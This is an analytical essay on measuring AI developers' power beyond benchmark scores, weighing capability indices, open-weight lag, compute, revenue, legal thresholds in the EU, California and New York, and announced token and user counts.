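# Measuring the real-world power of AI developers beyond benchmarks

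## What benchmarks say about AI developers and what they leave out

An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers include Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. People usually compare developers by their models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as solving maths problems or fixing software faults. The scores are public and easy to rank, and investors pay attention to them. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reported that the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 with scores near those of the best American models.

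The leading developers are close together on these scores. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A few days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beside it at the top. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the leading models by four months on average since January 2026.

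Yet developers with similar benchmark scores can have very different revenues. In September 2026, Moonshot's best model scored about five ECI points below Anthropic's, but Anthropic's annualised revenue was about 65 times Moonshot's, according to Rhodium Group estimates reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

### What the index measures

A single benchmark wears out. When it is new, most models fail nearly everything in it. Later the best ones pass nearly everything, and at either end the scores no longer separate strong models from weak ones. The ECI gets around this by fitting all the benchmarks at once. The statistical method comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes that

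expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means a small rise in capability takes models from mostly failing to mostly passing. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if those two have no benchmark in common.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A score of 174 is therefore not "16% better" than a score of 150, but scores can be compared with the pace of progress. Epoch found that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that trend to mid-November 2026 gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range.

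Each score is an estimate that can change after publication as more test results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* first reported 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 was at 166 by late October, and by November Epoch had GPT-6 Astra at 169. Gaps of two or three points are within the range of such revisions.

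A single number also averages over fields, so a firm that wants a coding tool could reasonably ignore the overall ranking. When Lee split the index by field, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. The next generation shows a similar pattern. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, a separate benchmark of 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, but calls it bad at software engineering.

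### Where the developers stand

The table shows each main developer's best model in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, with the 90% interval around its score. The last column gives the ECI standings that Epoch has reported since then.

| Developer | Best model on 1 September 2026 | ECI | 90% interval | Later standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 174 (Fable 5.2, November) |
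| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | roughly level with Fable 5.2 (GPT-6.2 Astra, November) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 166 (Gemini 4 Argon, October) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | – |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | – |
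| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of the rest in September and still are. The order below them is much less certain. The intervals of all six developers from Moonshot down to Meta include the range from 155.2 to 157.2, so the data are compatible with almost any ranking among them. Three days later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published its own index, in which Meta came third and Google seventh. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but two careful testers ranked Google and Meta in opposite order that week.

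Google has since moved up, with Gemini 4 Argon tying Fable 5.1 in October. Mantell and Stewart describe this as the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a further small gain for Gemini 4 Neon over Gemini 4 Carbon.

The newest figure for the Chinese developers comes from another scale, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, whose scores do not convert into ECI points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337.

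### The open-weight lag

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights, and "open source" only if the developer also publishes the training data and code. Claude and GPT are closed models, so their weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control, and customers send requests over the internet.

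The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch's average since January 2026 is four months, or eight ECI points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months rather than four, so the lag in months is a rough estimate. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

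How far open-weight models lag depends on the day they are measured. Raschka found that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched the level Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

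How far open-weight models lag also depends on the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag in cybersecurity than on the general index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

All these counts start from public releases, but Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. It seems likely, though hard to check, that closed developers hold models back for longer than open ones do. If so, the counts understate the gap between the organisations.

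### From a score to an amount of work

A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model can do a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models realistic tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November Hong repeated the exercise with newer models, and none of the six met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. This is a small set of tasks from one research group, so the exact percentage matters less than the group's explanation for the gap between scores and job performance. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than from people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models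 for the test.

Even perfect benchmark scores would measure only one model doing one task at a time, but a developer's reach depends on how many tasks its models do.

Language models read and write in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. A million tokens come to about 750,000 English words. Training produces a model, and inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Both need compute, meaning the chips and data centres that do the calculations. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools. For example, it might open a program's files, change some code, run the tests, read the errors and try again. Every step uses more tokens, so an agent can use far more than a chatbot answering a question.

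A benchmark score does not show how many tokens, how much time or how much money a model used to reach it. Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's main index with 65 points. O'Shei (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that it wrote 275 million tokens to get there, almost four times the median for competing systems, and took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. At that price, a million such tasks would cost about $27 million. Whether a developer can do that many depends on how much compute it can spare for inference, because that limits how many copies of the model it can run at once.

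Compute for serving tokens appears to be scarce. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla informally estimate in Epoch's June newsletter that the world's capacity to serve tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. They call the comparison difficult, and it is, because demand can't grow faster than supply for long without changing prices or waiting times. But if they are even roughly right, two developers with equally good models and unequal numbers of chips will do very different amounts of work.

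Benchmark scores also don't show who uses a model. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, came within three ECI points of OpenAI's best model of the time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used it for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but a model can clearly score high without being heavily used. Use can also be hard to see from outside. Gordon reports that the coding company Cursor has said it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. People who write software with Composer 2 are therefore relying on Moonshot's work, whether or not they know it.

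The developer of an open-weight model may not own the machines that run it. The Chinese-language article *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, by 张, describes a case from an October 2026 study by Epoch. On 26 August Z.ai published the weights of its GLM 5.3 Flash model and put the model on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models and hosts. A day later twelve other companies were selling access to the model, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Over the period the model's capabilities did not change and its total use rose by 17%, but Z.ai's share of that use fell from 88% to 22% and its daily token volume dropped by 70%.

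Closed developers keep control of their model weights, but governments can still block customers from using the models. Gordon reports that in June 2026 US officials briefly cut off access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for some users abroad and for foreign nationals. Anthropic's benchmark standing did not change, even though those users could no longer use its best models.

### Other measures of a developer's power

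Several other numbers come closer to how much work a developer can have done, and for whom. Each is an indicator, an observable number that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Epoch already keeps databases on some of them, including revenue and compute, which it describes in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The main candidates are these:

- Tokens served are a count of the text that a developer's models read and write, which companies sometimes announce and which routers such as OpenRouter log for the traffic that passes through them.
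- Computing capacity limits how much a developer can train and run, and outsiders reconstruct it from chip sales, electricity supply and spending.
- Revenue, together with signed contracts for future compute, gives an idea of what customers pay now and what the developer expects to need, with evidence from financial filings and press reports.
- Adoption by businesses is the share of firms that use or pay for a developer's products, which researchers estimate from payment records and surveys.
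- Government adoption leaves a trail in procurement records, where public bodies list what they have bought and from whom.
- The volume of work that agents do is the newest of the measures, and the evidence for it comes from public code records and from the usage logs that developers choose to release.

There is no reason to expect these to agree. According to Gordon's figures, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro in July 2026. At those prices, DeepSeek would have to sell about 57 times as many output tokens as Anthropic to earn the same revenue.

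## Theories of power and legal tests: what a good indicator must show

These measures disagree partly because they capture different things. Computing capacity is a resource a developer holds, tokens served measure its activity, and adoption by businesses and governments measures its reach into other organisations. Effects go beyond reach and are changes in what those organisations produce or decide.

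### Resources, activity, reach and effects

A developer can have any one of these without the next. It may own many chips, but it can't use them until they're connected to electricity, and chips that are training next year's model can't answer customers' requests at the same time.

Activity doesn't require customers either. None of the tokens that Fable 5.2 generated for Artificial Analysis's tests did a job for a customer. More importantly, if a developer's engineers run thousands of agents on their own code and research, its models do a great deal of work without any outside organisation using them.

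A developer can also have reach without having much effect. A bank might buy AI subscriptions for 50,000 employees, most of whom open the program once a month. Even heavy use may change little if a rival's model would have done the job nearly as well. A model's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody observes what would have happened, which is probably why most available indicators measure only reach.

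The order is not strict, because with an open-weight model, reach can grow while the developer's own activity shrinks, as happened to Z.ai with GLM 5.3 Flash.

Effects are closest to power in the everyday sense, which is the ability to make things turn out differently. Measuring the power of AI developers presents the same difficulty that political scientists face when they compare countries. They care about outcomes but can count only resources.

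### Lessons from the study of national power

Michael Beckley, a political scientist, argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that a country's power should be measured by its net resources, which are what remains after costs such as feeding, policing and protecting its own people. He says his colleagues rely instead on gross figures that don't subtract those costs, such as military spending and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. A poor country with a huge population can have a large GDP and very little to spare.

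Nobody has accounts of net resources going back two centuries, so Beckley uses a stand-in:

power = GDP × GDP per person

Suppose country A has a GDP of $2 trillion and a billion people, or $2,000 per person, while country B has a GDP of $1 trillion and 50 million people, or $20,000 per person. A is twice as powerful as B if power is measured by GDP alone. Beckley's measure multiplies GDP by GDP per person, so B is five times as powerful as A because it has half the GDP but ten times the GDP per person.

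Beckley tested this on long rivalries in which one country had more gross resources and the other had more net resources. China, for example, had a larger economy than Britain for much of the nineteenth century but repeatedly lost to it. He also compared how well different measures predicted the winners of wars and disputes involving great powers over about 200 years, and his measure did better than the gross ones. When he put it into statistical models from recent studies in leading journals, it improved the fit of most of them. Giving equal weight to total output and output per person is a rough choice, and other weights might work as well, but the tests are good evidence that gross totals are a misleading measure of power.

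The idea of net resources carries over to AI developers fairly well. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). While OpenAI's chips are serving those users, it can't use them to train a model or serve a new customer. A developer's net compute would be its total compute minus what it needs to serve existing users and fulfil existing contracts. Net compute is hard to estimate from outside, but it is closer than total compute to what the developer is free to use.

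The formula does not suit AI developers. If revenue per employee replaced GDP per person, a developer's score would rise when it dismissed staff, even though its customers are served mostly by chips. Developers can also rent capacity or raise money within months, while no country can expand its population that quickly. There is also no record of wars between developers against which to test a formula. Competition for customers is the closest equivalent, but revenue already reflects its results, so the test would be partly circular. Companies are also subject to governments, and Anthropic's resources did not help the foreign users whom US officials cut off in June 2026.

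Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, criticises scholars for concentrating on a country's ability to produce new inventions when they assess its technological strength. He argues that they should give more weight to diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy, because a few advanced laboratories can't raise a country's productivity by themselves.

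In Ding's account, counting discoveries would have underrated the United States in the late nineteenth century, when it was behind Europe in much of science but good at spreading new techniques among its firms. The same method overrated the Soviet Union after the Second World War, when it had impressive science but poor adoption. Ding sees a similar deficit in China today, which does much better on measures of innovation than on measures of adoption.

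For AI developers, the parallel is a model with high scores and few users. But a country's own economy benefits when a technology spreads through it, whereas much of the benefit from a developer's model goes to customers. With open weights, some of the income also goes to other companies that host the model. Adoption also depends largely on the customers' ability to retrain staff and reorganise work. Ding's argument is therefore a good reason to measure adoption, but it doesn't follow that the developer gains power in proportion to adoption.

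### Equal models, unequal compute

Lennart Heim applied a similar argument to compute in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and thought this would matter less than people feared. He pointed out that American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can put enough of them into one project to produce a competitive model. But it will have less compute left for experiments and serving customers, and fewer of its companies will be able to work at the frontier. Heim compared this to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can build one excellent product but can't make many of them.

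He then asks the reader to think of AI systems as virtual employees. If each needs a certain amount of compute, then

number of AI workers = compute available for inference ÷ compute per worker

With equally good models and ten times China's compute, the United States could field ten times as many AI workers. The tenfold figure is doubtful, since the commentary's own chart shows the United States with 77% of capacity and China with 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. The compute needed per worker matters just as much. If China had a tenth of the compute but its models used a quarter as much per task as American models, the United States could do only 2.5 times as many tasks.

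Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, gives the best reasons to doubt that compute is so decisive. The paper, written for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy of publishing model weights and charging little. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index at a quarter of the price. People had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

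Luong thinks this spread leads to better AI in two ways. In the digital loop, wide use helps improve the models, which then attract more users. In the physical loop, cheap models make it easier to use AI in factories, logistics networks and robots. These produce specialised data that competitors can't easily get, and developers can use it to train better models. US export controls restrict the chips that China needs for frontier training, but they do much less to slow the collection of factory data.

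Luong's argument answers part of Heim's case. An open-weight model's reach need not be limited by its developer's own compute, since a firm in Brazil can run Qwen on a rented American server without using any of Alibaba's chips. But every copy still needs a machine to run on, so China's total compute still limits how much AI work it can do at home, although smaller and more efficient models loosen that limit.

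The physical loop is more speculative. Luong writes that the data "may compound into advantages" but does not show that they have. The argument also concerns China rather than any one developer. A factory that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines keeps the data, and Alibaba gets them only if the factory shares them.

Heim's comparison is also between countries, and a national lead in compute doesn't necessarily give any one developer the same lead. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that both countries currently divide their chips among many companies. If one country has five times as much compute as another but splits it evenly among five developers, while the other gives everything to one, the best-equipped developer in each country has the same amount.

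### Revenue as an early sign of compute

Revenue also matters because it can pay for compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue leads to more compute, and the compute produces better AI. Revenue would then be a leading indicator, meaning that it moves before the thing it helps to predict. If a developer's sales triple this year, it can probably afford far more chips next year, and stronger models may follow.

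You and Bye track run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue (often one month's) scaled up to a full year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate revenue grew 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August.

Revenue often helps AI developers get compute by attracting investors. OpenAI's cloud compute bill for 2025 was set to exceed $15 billion, according to Epoch AI's data hub, but its run-rate revenue was only $5 billion at the start of that year and $13 billion in August. Sales alone couldn't have covered the bill. You and Bye allow for this by including the investment that revenue attracts. Revenue therefore matters partly because it persuades investors, and the loop could slow if investors lost confidence, even while customers kept paying.

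Revenue from AI products is a much weaker indicator of future compute for some developers. Google and Meta can also buy chips with advertising money. Chinese developers face export controls, which the AI Futures Project tentatively estimates raise their compute costs by about 60%, so the same revenue buys them less compute. Revenue is most useful as an early sign for OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on selling access to their models and can buy the best chips.

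### What the law counts

Legislators have already had to choose indicators because they wanted to put extra duties on only the most important developers and models.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as having "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges to be equivalent.

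When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Five concern the model itself, such as its number of parameters, training compute and benchmark results. The other two concern its use. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the law presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure. Reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically lead to designation, because the Commission must make the "overall assessment" described in AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*. The July 2026 amendments, set out in EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, changed other annexes but not this one.

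The business-user threshold could catch a model that took little compute to train but became popular with firms, which a threshold based on training compute alone would miss. Its weakness is that it counts registered users, and registration is a poor measure of use. A firm that downloads an open-weight model need not register with anyone, and a firm that uses a model inside another company's software may be registered only with that company. An inactive account counts as much as a carmaker running agents all day. A model that a developer keeps for its own staff has no outside business users, however much work it does.

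The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers, in two tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Both tiers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state their assessments of risks from using their models internally.

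The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) put the revenue threshold lower in an earlier draft, at $100 million, to avoid overburdening small startups. New York has since adopted California's $500 million threshold. Its RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by compute, but an amendment replaced that definition with the revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York act does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also excludes government laboratories, because the definition of a "person" reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* includes only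 nongovernmental bodies.

California's statute describes its intended targets as "well-resourced frontier developers", so its revenue threshold serves as a proxy for resources. The proxy works well for big companies because revenue from any business counts. Google and Meta far exceed the threshold on advertising alone. You and Bye estimated xAI's run-rate revenue at below $1 billion before SpaceX acquired it. SpaceX is now an affiliate, so its revenue from rockets and satellites also counts, regardless of xAI's own sales.

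The revenue threshold would miss a developer that had raised billions from investors but had no product to sell. It also lags behind growth. If a developer's run-rate revenue climbs steadily from $100 million in January to $800 million in December, its revenue for that calendar year is about $450 million, so it stays below the threshold throughout the next year. If its revenue then triples, as OpenAI's did in the year to August 2026, its run-rate will be $2.4 billion by the time it counts as large. A developer that reached the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations would fall outside both tiers, whatever it earned.

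### Four tests for an indicator

California expects to revise these definitions. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review them every year and consider, among other things, whether they are simple, whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. These criteria are sensible for a legal threshold, because developers need to know their duties, but an indicator of power has to meet somewhat different ones.

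A good indicator should be comparable across developers, so that equal numbers stand for roughly equal quantities. Revenue falls short of this because, as You and Bye note, when customers buy tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only the share it receives. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI would report $80.

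A good indicator should also be hard to inflate. One test is how easily a developer could double the number without doing any more useful work. Free offers can multiply registered accounts. Token counts rise whenever a model writes longer answers, even if the answers are no better. Audited revenue is harder to inflate because someone outside the company has to pay, and misstating it can bring legal penalties.

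An indicator's number should be attributable to the developer. This can be hard, as with Composer 2, which Cursor offers to its own customers but built on Moonshot's Kimi model. Counting Cursor's subscribers would leave Moonshot out, while counting everything built on Kimi would credit Moonshot with work it neither hosts nor gets paid for. Either count is acceptable if the indicator states which one it uses.

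Lastly, the indicator should be linked to something the developer can decide, such as its prices, who gets access, or which projects get its chips. Without that link, it may show that a model is important but not that its developer has power. The developer of a closed model can raise its price or refuse a customer. Alibaba can decide how to design the next Qwen model and whether to publish it, but it can't switch off the copies people have already downloaded.

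## Company announcements and router logs: tokens served

A token count is the most direct measure of a developer's activity. Every request adds to it, whether a person asks for a recipe or an agent repairs a program. Companies usually announce their totals at product launches or on investor calls, while router logs let outsiders compare developers week by week.

### What the companies announce

Google has published the best-known series of token counts. It announced 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025, 980 trillion that summer, 1,300 trillion in October 2025 and 3,200 trillion in May 2026, an almost sevenfold rise in a year. The totals cover all of Google's products and the tokens it sells to other companies.

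Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month would be about 290,000 words for every person on Earth if they were all English text. People don't exchange that much text with Google, so most of it must be material that software sends to the models, such as web pages, files and earlier parts of a conversation.

Google also reports a narrower number, the tokens that its own models process through its API. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and customers normally pay by the token. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025. The figure was more than 10 billion one quarter later, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*, and 16 billion by April 2026.

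OpenAI's announcements cover only its API. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute at its developer conference in October 2025, and the company told investors in spring 2026 that it had passed 15 billion a minute. The cloud division of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in December 2025 that the company's Doubao models were handling more than 50 trillion tokens a day.

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so

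tokens per month = tokens per minute × 43,200

The table converts the announcements to a common unit.

| Company | Date | Announced figure | Tokens per 30 days | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 1,300 trillion | all products and the API |
| Google | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 302 trillion | API only, Google's own models |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 259 trillion | API only, without ChatGPT |
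| ByteDance | December 2025 | over 50 trillion a day | over 1,500 trillion | Doubao models |
| OpenAI | spring 2026 | over 15 billion a minute | over 648 trillion | API only, without ChatGPT |
| Google | April 2026 | 16 billion a minute | 691 trillion | API only, Google's own models |
| Google | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 3,200 trillion | all products and the API |

The two best-known token counts from October 2025 differ fivefold, but they cover different products. Google's 1,300 trillion tokens a month includes its consumer products, while OpenAI's 259 trillion leaves out ChatGPT, which then had more than 800 million weekly users. On the API alone, Google processed 7 billion tokens a minute to OpenAI's 6 billion, a lead of about 17%. By the following spring the two were nearly level.

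Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many tokens ChatGPT would add. If its 800 million weekly users averaged 100,000 tokens a month, they would add 80 trillion a month. If they averaged a million, they would add 800 trillion, three times as much as the API. Long chats raise the average because the model usually processes the whole conversation again each time the user sends a message.

Google's two series also show roughly how much of its activity is for outside software. API tokens were 23% of the total in October 2025 and about 22% in May 2026, so the API and the rest of Google's AI use grew at about the same pace. Google doesn't publish how the non-API tokens divide among Search, the Gemini app and its other products.

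Microsoft said that more than 250 customers were on course to use over a trillion tokens each in a year, or at least 250 trillion in total, which is about 21 trillion a month. Google has said that nearly 350 of its customers each processed more than 100 billion tokens. Microsoft's threshold is ten times higher, so these counts don't show which company has more heavy users. Microsoft also sells access to other developers' models, especially OpenAI's, so its customers' tokens measure its cloud business more than its own models.

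### Why the count can rise without more useful work

When Google announced its figure of 1.3 quadrillion tokens, the German technology site The Decoder argued that the number mostly reflected the extra computation newer models do for each request, and so was a poor measure of how many people were using Google's AI or what they got from it. The objection is strong, because several things can raise a token count while the useful work stays the same.

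Rereading is probably the largest. At each step an agent usually sends the model everything it has read and written so far. Suppose that each step adds 2,000 tokens and the job takes 50 steps. The full record of the job is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens

of input. If the agent is clumsy and needs 100 steps, the total is 10.1 million, so twice the steps make four times the tokens. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that input made up 99% of agents' token use on its service in October.

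Companies that run models avoid much of the repeated calculation by caching, which means storing and reusing the results of earlier processing. In the 50-step job, up to 2.45 million of the 2.55 million input tokens could come from the cache. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs customers nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token. At those prices, full caching would cut the job's input bill to about a sixth but leave the token count unchanged. Some developers give an even larger discount. OpenAI (2026) charges $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, or $0.10 if they are cached.

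Google's and OpenAI's headline token counts don't separate input from output or cached tokens from new ones. A trillion cached tokens therefore count the same as a trillion newly generated ones, although the two differ enormously in cost and usually in value.

Models also differ in how many tokens they use to complete a task. Many reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning counts as output even though the developer may hide most of it from the user. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives results from Code Bench, a coding benchmark that Z.ai designed. Claude Fable 5 completed 39.5% of the tasks and used about 57,000 output tokens per task, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 completed 29.5% and used 120,000. Dividing tokens by completion rates gives about 144,000 tokens per completed task for Fable 5 and 407,000 for Opus 4.8. If a customer switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, they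 could complete the same number of tasks, and Anthropic's output count for that customer would fall by almost two-thirds.

Cheaper models can also be wordy. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de GLM-5.3-Flash* records that Z.ai's model generated 124 million tokens on the firm's standard tests, a quarter more than the median for comparable models.

The unit also varies, because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one tokenizer turns a contract into 10,000 tokens and another turns it into 13,000, the second developer reports 30% more activity for reading the same contract. This matters less than rereading, but it is enough to reverse a close ranking such as Google's 16 billion to OpenAI's 15 billion.

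Tokens also differ in how much compute they take. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter it uses. A model that uses 10 billion parameters for each token therefore does about a hundredth as much calculation per token as one that uses a trillion. A developer could multiply its token count by moving its chips from a large model to a small one.

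Some of Google's tokens come from Search, where a model often writes a summary above the results without the user asking for one. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that people were returning to Search more often because of these AI Overviews and the related AI Mode. If Google produced a billion summaries a day, and for each one a model read 5,000 tokens of web pages and wrote 200, that would come to 156 trillion tokens a month, about 5% of the May 2026 total. The real numbers could be quite different, but Google can clearly add many trillions of tokens by changing a default setting. Few other companies can put a model's answer in front of so many people, which is a kind of power, but these tokens aren't evidence that people chose the model.

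Customers also sometimes inflate the count. In 2026, "tokenmaxxing" became a name for treating heavy token use as a goal in itself, for instance to prove that a team had adopted AI. OpenRouter suggests that the practice's appeal had faded by autumn, when customers may have started watching their costs more closely. Weekly spending on OpenRouter has lagged behind token use since early October.

### The case for counting tokens anyway

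The Decoder's criticism applies much better to Google's total than to the API figures. API customers pay for their tokens, so a developer whose models waste them risks losing business to a cheaper rival. Generating tokens also takes up chips that the developer could have used for training or for another customer. And the figures come out sooner than most alternatives. Google's API count more than doubled between October 2025 and April 2026, too large an increase for a change of tokenizer to explain.

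OpenRouter's data give a rough measure of how much token growth overstates growth in demand. Between early January and late November 2026, paid tokens on the service grew 52-fold, while spending grew 8.4-fold because the average price per token fell by 84%. Token counts alone would therefore have overstated the growth in what customers were willing to pay by a factor of about six.

Spending, by contrast, can understate growth in useful work. If a model does a job as well as last year's at a tenth of the price, a customer can get ten times as much done without spending more. Useful work on OpenRouter probably grew between 8-fold and 52-fold.

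A token series is most reliable when it covers one developer's paid API over a fairly short period. It is much less reliable for ranking developers with different products, models and customers.

### Counting users instead

Companies announce numbers of active users more often than tokens. User numbers are easier to understand, and they don't rise when a model thinks for longer. In October 2025, OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT, and Google reported more than 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app. ChatGPT's lead was larger than the 150 million difference between these numbers, because a weekly count would usually miss someone who opens Gemini once a month.

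Chinese apps have large audiences too. 张 cites estimates from the data firm QuestMobile of about 380 million monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao, 170 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek.

Definitions can change from one announcement to the next. In *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, Willison (2025) recorded how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the company's figures with those from 2023. Weekly ChatGPT users had gone from 100 million to 800 million, and API traffic from 200 million tokens a minute to 6 billion. The number of developers had gone from 2 million to 4 million, but the 2 million was a weekly count and the 4 million included everyone who had "built with OpenAI", so those two numbers can't be used to measure growth.

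A count of active users, like a count of registered accounts, gives light and heavy users the same weight. According to figures from The Information that 张 reports, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, of whom roughly 5% paid in 2025, and OpenAI was spending $3.9 billion a year on inference for the rest. That is about $4.60 per free user per year, so most of them must be using it lightly. User counts also leave out nearly all API use, where one account may belong to a company that runs thousands of agents.

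### OpenRouter's logs

Company announcements appear irregularly, and each company decides what to include. OpenRouter's public data avoid both problems. Because each request passes through the service, it can record the model, the host, the number of tokens and the price. Its rankings page gives weekly totals, and CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) used a year of these totals to calculate each developer's share.

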